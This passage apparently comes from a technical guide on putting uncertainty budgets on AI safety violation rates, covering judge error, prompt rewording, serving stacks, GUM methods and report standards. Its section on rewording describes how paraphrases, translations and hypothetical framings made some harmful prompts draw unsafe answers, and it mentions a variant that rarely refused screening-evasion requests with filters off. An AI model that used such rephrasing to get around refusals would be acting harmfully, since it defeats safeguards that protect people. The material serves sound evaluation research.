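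Disagreement between judges helps to locate errors, although it misses those that all the judges share. In another of Messing's tests, nine people decided which country each of 50 responses about state institutions favoured. The judges' labels always matched the human majority where they hardly varied across judges and settings, but only 54.6% of the time in the third of responses where they varied most. An evaluator with a small budget for human labels can therefore send people the responses on which judges disagree, although a sample selected this way can't be used directly to estimate sensitivity and specificity.

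### Projecting the error of other designs

Messing's variance components also make it possible to predict the precision of evaluations that nobody has run yet. This is a design study, a method from educational testing, where researchers use it to decide how many questions and examiners an exam needs. Each component is divided by the number of independent values that the evaluation averages over. For N items, V wordings of the instructions, M judges and R repeats, and with the temperature terms left out for simplicity, the formula is

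u² = σ_i²/N + σ_v²/V + σ_iv²/(NV) + σ_ij²/(NM) + σ_vj²/(VM) + σ_e²/(NVMR)

The subscripts stand for items (i), wordings (v), judges (j) and repeats (e), and two letters together mark an interaction. With 141 items, the formula divides the large item–judge component by 423 if there are three judges, but by only 141 if there is one.

For the safety test, Messing projects these changes in the variance:

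- Doubling the number of items reduces it by 38.7%.
- Using one judge instead of three increases it by 106%.
- Adding five more repeats reduces it by less than 0.1%.

A design with three judges and three wordings cuts the standard error by 49% compared with a single judge, wording and run, and costs nine times as much. The full design cuts it by only another 3% and costs 120 times as much. A pilot with 30 items, two wordings and three repeats needs 180 labels and costs less than a dollar. It can identify the largest component it covers, but measuring the item–judge interaction takes at least two judges.

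The formula has no term for a judge that is stricter than the others on every item, because Messing treats the judges as fixed choices. More items would not reduce this difference, so the evaluator also has to report the rate for each judge. A design study improves precision but not accuracy, which still requires human labels. If the evaluator has already corrected the judge against a representative human-labelled sample, that correction covers the judge's departures from the human standard. A separate entry in the uncertainty budget for disagreement between judges would then count part of the same error twice.

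### Rewording the test prompts

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested how models react when someone rephrases a harmful request, which Messing's result for wording doesn't measure. They took 370 harmful prompts from two public collections and made four new versions of each: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models received every version at temperature zero, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses.

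| Model | Unsafe, original wording | Lowest and highest rate over the five versions | Prompts unsafe in at least one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 7.3% to 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 4.3% to 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 10.8% to 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 6.5% to 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 6.8% to 20.0% | 25.1% |

No version was the most dangerous for every model. Of the 20 comparisons with the original wording, only 6 were statistically significant, and most of those were decreases. The English paraphrase changed the rate by −5.1 to +1.6 percentage points. The larger decreases for indirect questions are partly artificial, because the judge rated only 82.4% of those questions as keeping the original harmful intent.

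Individual prompts were less stable than the averages. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of prompts drew a safe response in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version. Repeating the original wording would not have revealed these prompts. When Zhou and colleagues sent the original prompts five times to two of the models, none of the 370 changed from safe to unsafe, although almost all of DeepSeek's repeated responses differed in their text.

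The last column of the table shows how many prompts were unsafe in at least one of the five versions, which is not a violation rate. Like the any-of-k rate, it can only rise as the evaluator adds versions, and it describes a user who keeps rephrasing a request until one version works. On average, testing a single version found 53% of these prompts, and testing three found 85%. Other rewordings might have exposed more, since three of the four used the same translation software. The models are also older than today's leading ones, and the limit of 256 tokens per response may have cut off some harmful content.

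Harmless requests show the same instability. Zhou and colleagues found that between 6% and 18% of 250 harmless prompts were answered in the original wording but refused in another. The effect also depends on the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of older open models, found that several refused far more often to rate whether a text was offensive when the prompt did not insist on an answer. The wording made almost no difference on a task about logical relations between sentences.

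How wording enters the uncertainty budget depends on how the evaluator chose the prompts. If 500 prompts came from many writers with different styles, the variance between prompts already includes chance differences in wording, and a separate entry would count them twice. If all 500 are direct requests in English, their shared style may shift the measured rate in a way that the variance between prompts doesn't show. The evaluator can estimate this shift by rewriting a random sample of, say, 100 prompts in several other styles and comparing the rate for each original with the rates for its rewrites. The evaluator can omit this entry if the measurand covers only direct English requests.

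## Building the uncertainty budget

An uncertainty budget combines the separate estimates for prompts, responses, batching, serving stacks and the judge into a single uncertainty for the violation rate. Bokulich and Parker's *Understanding Data Uncertainty* gives the example of measuring the length of a piece of string. The largest uncertainty, 3.0 mm, comes from the string not lying straight. Stretching and frayed ends add 2.0 mm each, and five smaller sources, such as the tape measure's calibration, add between 0.1 and 0.5 mm each. The total is the square root of the sum of the squares, 4.2 mm. Without the five smaller sources it would be 4.1 mm, so a better tape measure would barely reduce the total.

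### The GUM procedure

The string budget follows the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*, which metrologists call the GUM. Its procedure has five main steps:

1. Write a measurement model, Y = f(X₁, …, X_N). This equation calculates the measurand Y from all the inputs that noticeably affect the result or its uncertainty.
2. Estimate the value xᵢ and the standard uncertainty uᵢ of each input.
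3. Find each input's sensitivity coefficient cᵢ, which is the change in the result per unit change in that input. Mathematically, it is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ. The input contributes |cᵢ|uᵢ to the uncertainty of the result.
4. Combine the contributions into the combined standard uncertainty u_c.
5. Multiply u_c by a coverage factor k to get the expanded uncertainty U.

The formula for step 4 is

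u_c² = Σᵢ (cᵢuᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ cᵢcⱼuᵢuⱼrᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the estimates of inputs i and j. The terms in the second sum are the covariance terms, and they are zero if the estimates are independent. The coverage factor is usually between 2 and 3. A factor of 2 gives an interval of about 95% if the distribution of the result is close to normal and no major entry depends on just a few observations.

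Step 2 allows two kinds of evaluation. A Type A evaluation is a statistical analysis of repeated observations. A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as earlier measurements, published research or a manufacturer's specification. In one of JCGM's examples, a handbook gives a property of copper as 16.52 units and says only that the error should not exceed 0.40. If every value within 0.40 of 16.52 is equally likely, the standard deviation is the half-width of that range divided by √3, so the standard uncertainty is 0.40 / √3, or about 0.23.

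The two types do not correspond to random and systematic error. For example, a judge's false alarms are a systematic error, but an evaluator can estimate the uncertainty of the correction for them statistically, from a sample of human labels.

Combining Type A and Type B uncertainties makes sense if uncertainty describes what the evaluator knows. NIST's *Measurement Uncertainty* takes this view and represents incomplete knowledge of the measurand by a probability distribution. According to JCGM, a Type B evaluation can be as reliable as a Type A evaluation, especially one based on few observations. Even a standard deviation estimated from 10 readings has an uncertainty of 24%. But the level of a 95% interval then depends partly on the evaluator's judgement, so there is no guarantee that 95% of such intervals will contain the true value.

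### A model for the worked example

Suppose the evaluator wants to know the violation rate for all similar prompts when the model runs on any correctly configured serving stack under normal load. The measurement model is

θ = (p + δ_batch + δ_stack + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the correction for the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), with two extra inputs. The flagged rate p is 3.7%. The terms δ_batch and δ_stack adjust p for any difference between the conditions of the test and those in the definition. The evaluator doesn't know which way either effect goes, so the best estimate of both is zero, but they stay in the model because their true values are uncertain. If the evaluator had found a significant shift, JCGM would advise correcting the result for it rather than widening the uncertainty to cover it.

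People have labelled 1,000 safe responses and 100 violations, some taken from other tests because violations are rare. The judge flagged 10 of the safe responses and 90 of the violations, so its specificity is 99% and its sensitivity is 90%. The corrected rate is again 0.027 / 0.89, or 3.0%.

The sensitivity coefficients come from differentiating the model:

- For the flagged rate and the two adjustments, the coefficient is 1 / 0.89, or 1.12.
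- For the specificity, it is (1 − θ) / 0.89, or 1.09.
- For the sensitivity, it is −θ / 0.89, or −0.034.

An error of one percentage point in the judge's specificity therefore changes the result by more than a point, while the same error in its sensitivity changes it by only 0.03 points. An evaluator can estimate an input's contribution without calculus by raising that input by its standard uncertainty and recalculating. For example, raising the specificity from 99.00% to 99.31% moves the corrected rate from 3.03% to 3.37%, a contribution of 0.34 points.

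### The completed budget

The uncertainties and contributions in the table are in percentage points.

| Source | Basis | Type | Standard uncertainty | Coefficient (size) | Contribution | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Spread of rates across 500 prompts | A | 0.54 | 1.12 | 0.60 | 37% |
| Random draw of responses | 10 responses per prompt | A | 0.21 | 1.12 | 0.23 | 5% |
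| Batch | Uniform within ±0.16 | B | 0.09 | 1.12 | 0.10 | 1% |
| Serving stack | Uniform within ±1.0 | B | 0.58 | 1.12 | 0.65 | 43% |
| Judge's specificity | 1,000 safe responses | A | 0.31 | 1.09 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 100 violations | A | 3.0 | 0.034 | 0.10 | 1% |
| Combined | | | | | 0.99 | |

The range for batching comes from Kadadekar's corrected estimate that changing the batch altered 0.16% of labels. If every change went in the same direction, the violation rate would move by 0.16 percentage points. The range for the serving stack comes from Xu and Chen's test, in which no accuracy score changed by more than 1.0 percentage point when the GPU changed. Neither figure comes from the model in the worked example.

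With k = 2, the expanded uncertainty is 2.0 points. The result is 3.0% ± 2.0 percentage points, or 1.0% to 5.0%.

The simple formula for a proportion, which treats all 5,000 responses as independent, gives a standard uncertainty of 0.27 percentage points. Its 95% interval around the uncorrected rate is 3.2% to 4.2%, which is about a quarter as wide as the budget's interval and excludes the corrected rate of 3.0%.

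### Where to spend the next effort

Reducing a small contribution barely lowers the combined standard uncertainty, because the contributions are squared before they are added. The table shows the effect of several possible changes.

| Change | Combined standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.99 |
| Collect 100 responses per prompt instead of 10 | 0.96 |
| Label 4,000 safe responses instead of 1,000 | 0.94 |
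| Use 1,000 prompts instead of 500 | 0.88 |
| Average the results from three serving stacks | 0.77 |
| Limit the result to the tested stack | 0.75 |

Collecting 45,000 more responses to the same prompts is the worst choice because it reduces the uncertainty by only about 2%. Running the same prompts on two more stacks takes 10,000 responses and reduces the uncertainty by 22%, if the standard deviation between stacks is 0.41 points, as in the earlier example.

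A standard deviation from three stacks has only two degrees of freedom (the number of results minus one). The evaluator can check whether k = 2 is still large enough by calculating the effective degrees of freedom of the whole budget with the Welch–Satterthwaite formula:

ν_eff = u_c⁴ / Σᵢ (|cᵢ|uᵢ)⁴/νᵢ

where νᵢ is the number of degrees of freedom for input i. The answer here is more than 100, so k = 2 is adequate. The poorly known stack entry has become a small part of the total, and the entry for prompts, based on 500 results, now dominates.

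Limiting the result to one stack costs nothing, but it changes the measurand, so the result no longer covers other stacks.

### Double counting and missing noise

JCGM warns against counting an effect twice. A Type B entry should cover only the part of an effect that the scatter between repeated observations doesn't already include. The batch entry may therefore be too large if the server load changed during the main test. Removing the entry would reduce the total only from 0.99 to 0.98 points.

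A separate entry for the judge's repeatability would count the judge's inconsistency twice, because the entry for responses already includes it. The entries for specificity and sensitivity cover a different source of uncertainty, the limited number of human-labelled responses.

Repeats can also contain less noise than they should. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes a study of 350,000 ratings that asked each language model judge to rate every response three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeated sets were byte-for-byte identical because the service was returning stored responses. Anand discovered the fault only because the logs included an identifier for each response. If the same thing happened to the 10 responses per prompt in the worked example, the uncertainty of the rate on these 500 prompts would appear to be zero when it was really 0.65 points.

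### Correlated inputs

The budget assumes that the errors in the six inputs are independent. JCGM uses an example to show how this assumption can fail. Ten 1,000-ohm resistors are calibrated against the same standard, which gives each an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. When they are connected in series, the uncertainty of the total is 1 ohm, because an error in the standard affects all ten in the same direction. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32 ohms.

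The same happens when one judge labels responses on ten topics. If its estimated specificity is too high, it is too high for every topic, and averaging the topics doesn't reduce the error. An evaluator who corrected each topic separately and treated the results as independent would enter 0.11 points for specificity instead of 0.34. JCGM solves this by including the shared influence as a separate input, as the measurement model above does with a single specificity for the whole test.

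Correlation can also reduce the uncertainty. If the human-labelled responses come from the same prompts as the main test, prompts that provoke false alarms raise the flagged rate and lower the estimated specificity. These errors partly cancel in the corrected rate. With a correlation of −0.3, the combined standard uncertainty would fall from 0.99 to 0.92 points.

An evaluator who doesn't know a correlation can try an extreme value to see whether it matters. If the errors for batching and the serving stack were perfectly correlated, the total would rise to only 1.05 points. The assumption of independence therefore matters much less than the size of the stack entry.

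### Intervals that extend below zero

The GUM's formula treats the measurement model as a straight line near the estimate and usually leads to a symmetric interval. When violations are rare, that interval can include negative rates, which are impossible. If the judge flags only 2.0% of another language model's responses and the standard uncertainties of the inputs stay the same, the corrected rate is 1.1% and the interval is −0.9% to 3.1%.

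One alternative is Monte Carlo propagation, which uses random numbers instead of sensitivity coefficients:

1. Give every input a probability distribution, such as a uniform distribution from −1.0 to +1.0 points for the serving stack.
2. Draw one value at random for each input and calculate the violation rate from the model.
3. Repeat this many times, for example a million.
4. Sort the calculated rates and report the range that contains the middle 95%.

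JCGM regards the Monte Carlo method as the best way to check the simpler formula in a particular case, and its draft collection of examples from December 2024 solves several problems both ways. NIST's free web application, the Uncertainty Machine, runs both calculations. For the original example, with normal distributions for the Type A entries and uniform ones for the Type B entries, the Monte Carlo interval is about 1.1% to 4.9%, so the simpler formula is good enough here.

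For the model with the lower rate, Monte Carlo propagation isn't enough by itself, because about 13% of the calculated rates are negative and a violation rate can't be below zero. Discarding the negative values gives an interval of about 0.1% to 3.1%. The large share of negative values is also a reason to question the inputs. A shift of a full percentage point between stacks is probably less likely when the model rarely comes close to a violation.

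Another option is to calculate the interval on the log-odds scale, where any value corresponds to a rate between 0% and 100%. The standard uncertainty on this scale is approximately u_c / (θ(1 − θ)). Converting the limits back to percentages gives 1.6% to 5.8% for the original example. For the model with the lower rate, it gives 0.2% to 6.3%, and the upper limit is twice the Monte Carlo one. The approximation is poor here because the standard uncertainty is almost as large as the rate. The log-odds scale is convenient when the uncertainty is a small fraction of the rate; otherwise, Monte Carlo propagation is safer.

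### Weak Type B ranges

The largest entry in the budget also has the weakest basis. The evaluator has taken a limit of 1.0 point on changes in accuracy between two similar GPUs and applied it to the violation rate of a different model on every reasonable serving stack. Other evaluators could defend other limits:

| Range for the serving stack | Combined standard uncertainty (points) | Upper end of the interval |
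|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 points | 0.81 | 4.7% |
| ±1.0 points | 0.99 | 5.0% |
| ±2.0 points | 1.50 | 6.0% |

The shape of the distribution matters less than its width. If values near the middle of the range seem more likely than those at the ends, a triangular distribution may be more realistic. Its standard deviation is the half-width divided by √6. For a range of ±1.0 points, using it would reduce the total from 0.99 to 0.88 points.

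The batch entry could also be much too small. In Kadadekar's study of 15 models, labels changed in up to 2.39% of cases. A range of ±2.39 points would make batching the largest entry in the budget, at 1.55 points. That range is probably too wide, because it covers the case where every change goes in the same direction. Across all the models, about two thirds of the changes were towards refusal, so the net shift was only about a third of the total.

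A published range is therefore most useful for deciding which sources to measure. JCGM recommends collecting more data when an entry based only on limits contributes significantly to the total. In the worked example, this means running the test on at least one more stack. A paired test of batching can be done later if the model's text hardly changes with the batch.

### Sources that nobody has listed

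A budget can't include an effect that nobody has thought of. Bokulich and Parker describe a case from 2011, when physicists on the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The team had prepared a careful budget, with 6.9 nanoseconds of statistical uncertainty and 7.4 of systematic uncertainty, so the result was six standard uncertainties away from the speed of light. The budget didn't include the real causes, which were a loose fibre-optic cable and a clock that drifted.

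Most physicists suspected a mistake because the result contradicted the theory of relativity. Safety evaluators have no comparable theory, so a violation rate of 3.0% would not look suspicious even if a software fault had produced it. In Anand's study, some judges returned empty responses because the token limit was too low, which silently removed them from the panel. Such mistakes don't belong in an uncertainty budget, since the evaluator can fix them once they are found.

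As a check, JCGM recommends comparing the scatter between real results with the scatter that the budget predicts. In the earlier example with four institutes, the reproducibility standard deviation was 0.61 points. If the institutes used the same prompts and judge, only the responses, the batching and the serving stack would differ between them. The budget's standard uncertainties for these sources, 0.21, 0.09 and 0.58 points, combine to 0.62. A standard deviation of 1.5 points between institutes would instead suggest that a source was missing or that an entry was too small. The check can't detect an error that all the institutes share, such as a fault in the judge.

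Leaving a source of uncertainty out of the budget does more harm as the amount of data grows. Messing showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbot responses. The usual 95% intervals, based on one judge and one wording of its instructions, worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all the judges and wordings.

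Finding a new source of uncertainty normally increases the stated uncertainty, even though the evaluator now knows more. An evaluator who lists only a few sources may therefore appear to have made a more precise measurement than one who lists them all. Readers need to see both budgets to compare two ± figures fairly.

### Generalizability theory

Messing's work on judges is based on generalizability theory, which researchers in education and psychology use to combine sources of error. Classical test theory puts all the error in a score into a single term. Generalizability theory divides it among sources called facets, such as raters, test items and occasions, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. A generalizability study varies the facets and estimates how much variance each one causes, and a design study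 like Messing's uses those estimates.

Both methods add variances, and both require deciding which conditions the result should cover. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, distinguishes random facets from fixed ones. A facet is random if the conditions in the study represent a wider range of acceptable conditions, and fixed if they are the only ones of interest. The evaluator in the worked example makes the same choice when deciding whether the result should apply to all serving stacks or only to the tested one.

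The main advantage of generalizability theory is that it includes interactions, which a simple budget can miss, such as a judge's unusual strictness with one particular model. Anand studied this interaction by having nine judges rate the responses of 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three sets of instructions each. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. With one judge and an unlimited number of test items, it approaches

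σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

where σ_s² is the variance between systems and σ_sj² is the variance from the interaction between systems and judges. The formula doesn't contain the number of items, so adding more can't raise this limit. For questions from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the limit was 0.60, below the conventional target of 0.80. It rose to just under 0.80 when Anand left out three judges, including one chosen for being weak.

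The limit also depends on how judges give their verdicts. It was 0.99 when they chose the better of two responses instead of rating each from 0 to 5, although the response they saw first won 8.6 percentage points more often. These results concern response quality, not safety, but they are another reason to estimate the judge's specificity separately for each model.

The main weakness of generalizability theory is that it can measure only what the study varies. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that data from one judge with one wording of its instructions contain no separate variance component for the judge. The judge's errors are mixed with the other components. A GUM budget can still include a Type B entry for an effect that the evaluator could not vary. It can also correct for a known bias, whereas a generalizability study would show no variance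 between judges that all missed the same violations.

The purpose of the test also affects which errors count. The tutorial on language learners separates relative error, which changes the ranking of the responses, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that affect all the scores equally. A judge that is too strict with every model by the same amount has little effect on their ranking but makes every violation rate too high. The budget for the worked example covers absolute error because the result is a rate for one model.

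An evaluator can use both methods together. A small generalizability study can supply the Type A entries for judges, wordings and serving stacks that are easy to vary. The GUM's measurement model can then combine those entries with corrections and Type B entries for everything else.

### How complete a budget has to be

By JCGM's standard, a measurement model is adequate if it corrects for all known effects and its uncertainty reflects every factor that could reasonably affect the estimate. Bokulich and Parker consider this too demanding because many decisions don't need such a complete budget, which takes time and money to prepare. They also consider it not demanding enough, because it doesn't specify how accurate each correction and entry has to be. They argue that people should judge an uncertainty estimate by whether it is adequate for its purpose.

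Their example is someone using a rain gauge to find out whether more than nine inches of rain fell in a month. If the largest source of uncertainty is the correction for wind, and even that is far too small to change the answer, they don't need to estimate the others. The budget is incomplete but adequate for this question, though it might be inadequate for a study of small changes in rainfall.

Evaluators can therefore test a Type B entry by varying its range and checking whether the conclusion changes. Suppose a company wants to know whether the violation rate in the worked example is below 10%. With a range of ±2.0 points for the serving stack, the upper end of the interval is 6.0%, so the rough estimate is good enough. If the company asks whether the rate is below 5.5%, the answer is yes with a range of ±1.0 points but uncertain with ±2.0. The evaluator then has to test more stacks, because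 the conclusion depends on a range that was largely a guess.

When the evidence supports both a wide and a narrow range, the choice also depends on the purpose. Metrologists have argued about this since at least the 1960s. Some prefer wide ranges because they are more likely to contain the true value. Others object that wide ranges hide discoveries by making conflicting results appear to agree. Bokulich and Parker conclude that neither policy is always right. A regulator deciding whether to allow a dangerous model should probably prefer a wide range for the serving stack, since underestimating the risk could cause serious harm. A researcher studying whether stacks affect refusals needs a narrow range, because a range of ±2.0 points would make almost any difference look normal.

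The weakness of this approach is that the person who prepares the budget may also choose the purpose. A developer could leave out the serving stack because the result is only for internal use, then later quote the same figure to customers. JCGM's demand for completeness gives some protection. In practice the two positions are fairly close, since JCGM also accepts that the effort should suit the recipient's needs and asks only for sources that contribute meaningfully. An evaluator can satisfy both by listing every known source, even those with only a rough range, and precisely measuring only the ones that could change the decision.

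## What an evaluation report should state

An uncertainty budget is useful to readers only if the evaluator publishes it, along with a description of the model, settings and prompts it applies to. Four documents offer guidance on this, though none gives complete instructions for reporting a violation rate:

- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. It is the Network's first best-practice guidance, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and is meant for outside evaluators who run existing tests.
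- NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests. It came out as a draft in January 2026 and was open for comment until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network's guidance still cites the draft, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since.
- The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models who choose to sign it. Its Appendix 3 sets requirements for model evaluations.
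- ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories in any field. Laboratories that want accreditation have to meet it.

The Network's guidance excludes refusal testing, propensity evaluations (which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), and the interpretation of results. NIST's next draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), doesn't fill this gap, because uplift studies measure how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) Most of the advice on record-keeping and repeated trials still applies to refusal tests.

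### Repeated trials and stated uncertainty

The Network asks evaluators to run repeated trials, state the uncertainty, and document the number of trials per test item. It also notes that output still varies at temperature zero, so greedy decoding is not a reason to skip repeated trials.

However, the guidance doesn't ask for a budget that shows which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. In the worked example, one evaluator could follow the guidance and report 3.7% ± 0.4 percentage points, which covers only the uncertainty from randomly drawing responses to the 500 prompts. Another could report 3.0% ± 2.0 points, which covers the whole budget. The first result looks five times as precise, although both come from the same 5,000 responses.

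NIST's draft considers more than the sampling of responses and the choice of test items. According to Princeton University, it recognises that the prompt format and the test environment can cause random or systematic variation that the statistical analysis leaves out. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to measure these effects by deliberately changing the conditions. They also want to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft mainly treats the number of trials as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

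A fixed minimum number of responses per prompt would be easy to check, but it could waste money when prompts are cheap and only the average matters. With or without a minimum, the report should give the number of prompts and the number of responses separately, because "5,000 responses" could mean 10 responses to each of 500 prompts or one to each of 5,000.

ISO/IEC 17025 comes closest to requiring an uncertainty budget. A laboratory has to identify what contributes to its measurement uncertainty and evaluate that uncertainty. If the test method rules out a rigorous evaluation, the laboratory can estimate the uncertainty from theory or practical experience, much like a Type B entry. But a test report has to state the uncertainty only if it matters for the validity or use of the result, if the customer asks for it, or if it affects whether the result meets a limit. The standard doesn't require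 the laboratory to publish the budget, so a customer who wants it should ask for it in the contract.

### Identifying what the evaluator tested

ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a report to identify the tested item unambiguously. A model's name is not enough, because it doesn't show how a provider runs the model. The Network therefore asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, any known serving details, the sampling settings, the prompt templates and the exact version of the test code. Evaluators should also state whether the model's safeguards were switched on, and keep full logs of the model's responses and the judge's assessments.

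An evaluation report should state which safeguards were active as well as the model's name, because variants with the same name can give very different results. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes outside tests of several variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards. One early variant, with its separate biological filters disabled, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout.

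An evaluator may know very little about how a rented model is served. The report should list the missing details as unknown, so that readers don't assume the evaluator checked them.

The Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This can reveal faults in the set-up, such as the extra tokens that some inference engines insert. But an evaluator who looks for faults only when the results disagree with the developer's will tend to make corrections that bring the two closer. If the report lists every fault found, with the result before and after its correction, readers can judge whether this has happened.

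### What the EU Code means by reproducibility

Appendix 3 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Code defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent results with the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions. This definition is narrower than JCGM's, which covers different measuring systems and procedures. A test could meet the Code's definition on one serving stack and still give a different violation rate on another.

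The Code mentions wider variation under internal validity. Its examples of how to demonstrate internal validity include large enough samples, agreement between annotators, and repeated runs "under different conditions and in different environments". None of these is mandatory, and Appendix 3 doesn't prescribe a number of runs, an interval or a budget.

A developer can demonstrate reproducibility by having an independent party repeat the evaluation, by passing peer review, or by giving the EU's AI Office the data, code and documentation. Documentation makes a repeat possible, but only an actual repeat gives an estimate of the reproducibility standard deviation.

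A report should give the dates of access, as SecureBio's does, because they show how much time the evaluator had to repeat tests. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, including design, debugging and analysis. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report 18 days later, a week after receiving the updated variants. An evaluator with ready-made tests may need fewer than 20 business days, but a week leaves little time to repeat a test on another serving stack or have people check a large sample of labels.

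### Reports from autumn 2026

In September, Anthropic reported a harmless rate of 99.90% ± 0.15% for Claude Fable 5.1. The meaning of this range depends on whether ± marks a 95% interval or one standard error. If the responses were independent, the uncertainty corresponds to about 1,700 responses under the first reading and about 440 under the second. The second reading is less likely, because a violation rate of 0.10% would amount to less than one violation in 440 responses.

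Validating the judge is especially important when the rate is this low. A judge with a specificity of 99.9% would flag 0.10% of the responses from a perfectly safe model. Measuring that specificity to within a standard error of 0.03 percentage points would take about 11,000 human-labelled safe responses. Having people read every flagged response would take much less work, since there would be only a handful. That removes the false alarms, and people can then check a random sample of the other responses to put an upper limit on how many violations the judge missed. A report should state whether people did both checks.

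Counts are more useful than percentages when a test has few runs. Readers can calculate lower bounds on the success rates in AISI's Zero Energy test only because they know the number of completed runs. SecureBio's finding that a variant refused every request also needs a count, because 20 refusals in 20 independent requests would be compatible with a violation rate of up to 14%, and 300 in 300 with up to 1%.

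OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for fixed jailbreak prompts and multi-turn jailbreaks, which keeps the two measurands apart. It also has sections on tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research. Outside tests add independent evidence, but they measure reproducibility only if the outside team and the developer run the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log, so readers who quote a figure can check whether OpenAI has revised it.

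Researchers have also begun to study the quality of the reports. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google on transparency and how far outsiders can verify their contents. Such comparisons would be easier if every developer stated the same basic items for each result.

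### A model statement

For the worked example, the evaluator could publish the following:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Measurand | Average probability that a response breaks the written safety rule, as an expert panel would apply it, for direct English requests similar to the test prompts, at a temperature of 1, on any correctly configured serving stack under normal load |
| Result | 3.0% ± 2.0 percentage points (expanded uncertainty, k = 2, about 95% coverage) |
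| Data | 500 prompts with 10 responses each; the judge flagged 185 of 5,000 responses (3.7%) |
| Correction | For the judge's specificity of 99% (from 1,000 human-labelled safe responses) and sensitivity of 90% (from 100 violations) |
| Budget (contributions in percentage points) | Choice of prompts 0.60; random draw of responses 0.23; batch 0.10 and serving stack 0.65 (both from published ranges for other models); judge's specificity 0.34; judge's sensitivity 0.10; combined standard uncertainty 0.99 |
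| Held fixed | Model version, system prompt, temperature, length limit, serving stack, judge and judge's instructions |
| Not assessed | Other languages, disguised requests, conversations of several turns, repeated attempts by one user, mistakes in the human labels |

An appendix can hold the full budget table, the details of the fixed settings, the judge's instructions and the results for each prompt. If some prompts are too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can replace them with ID numbers and still release the counts. Others can then recalculate the uncertainty or estimate the any-of-k rate.

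The budget lets readers adapt the result to their own purpose. A company that will use exactly the tested stack can leave out the stack entry, and someone who distrusts the published range for the stack can substitute a wider one. Readers can do neither if the report gives only "3.0% ± 2.0 points".

"Held fixed" and "not assessed" are separate because they have different consequences. The evaluator used a single serving stack, but the uncertainty budget includes an allowance for others. The budget includes no allowance for disguised requests, which are outside the measurand, or for mistakes in the human labels, which could still make the result wrong.

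### Rounding

According to JCGM's guide to uncertainty, two significant digits are usually enough for an uncertainty. The result should then be rounded to the same decimal place. In the worked example, the correction gives 3.0337% and the expanded uncertainty is 1.98 points, so the evaluator should report 3.0% ± 2.0 points. The extra digits in 3.0337% would be meaningless because the true rate could easily be a whole point higher or lower.

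The evaluator should round only at the end of the calculation. Rounding the flagged rate from 3.7% to 4% before applying the judge's error rates would give a corrected rate of 3.4% instead of 3.0%.

Writing "± 2.0 percentage points" is safer than writing "± 2.0%", which some readers could take as 2% of the result, or 0.06 points if the result is 3%. Near the ends of the scale, rounding can hide violations. A model with one violation in 5,000 responses has a harmless rate of 99.98%, which rounds to 100.0% at one decimal place. Reporting the number of violations as well avoids this.

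### Choosing the best of several configurations

Evaluators often try several prompt formats, system prompts or sampling settings before deciding which result to report. If they report the lowest violation rate, it will tend to be too low even when all the configurations are equally safe, because random variation usually puts the lowest of several measurements below the true rate.

Suppose 10 configurations all have a true flagged rate of 3.7% on the 500 prompts. With 10 responses per prompt, each measured rate has a standard uncertainty of 0.21 percentage points from the random draw, and the lowest of the 10 will average about 3.4%. With one response per prompt, the standard uncertainty is 0.65 points and the lowest rate will average about 2.7%.

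The usual 95% interval doesn't correct for reporting the lowest of 10 measured rates. Each measured rate has a 2.5% chance of being so low that its interval lies entirely below the true rate. The chance that this happens to none of the 10 is 0.975¹⁰, or 78%, so the interval around the lowest result contains the true rate only about 78% of the time.

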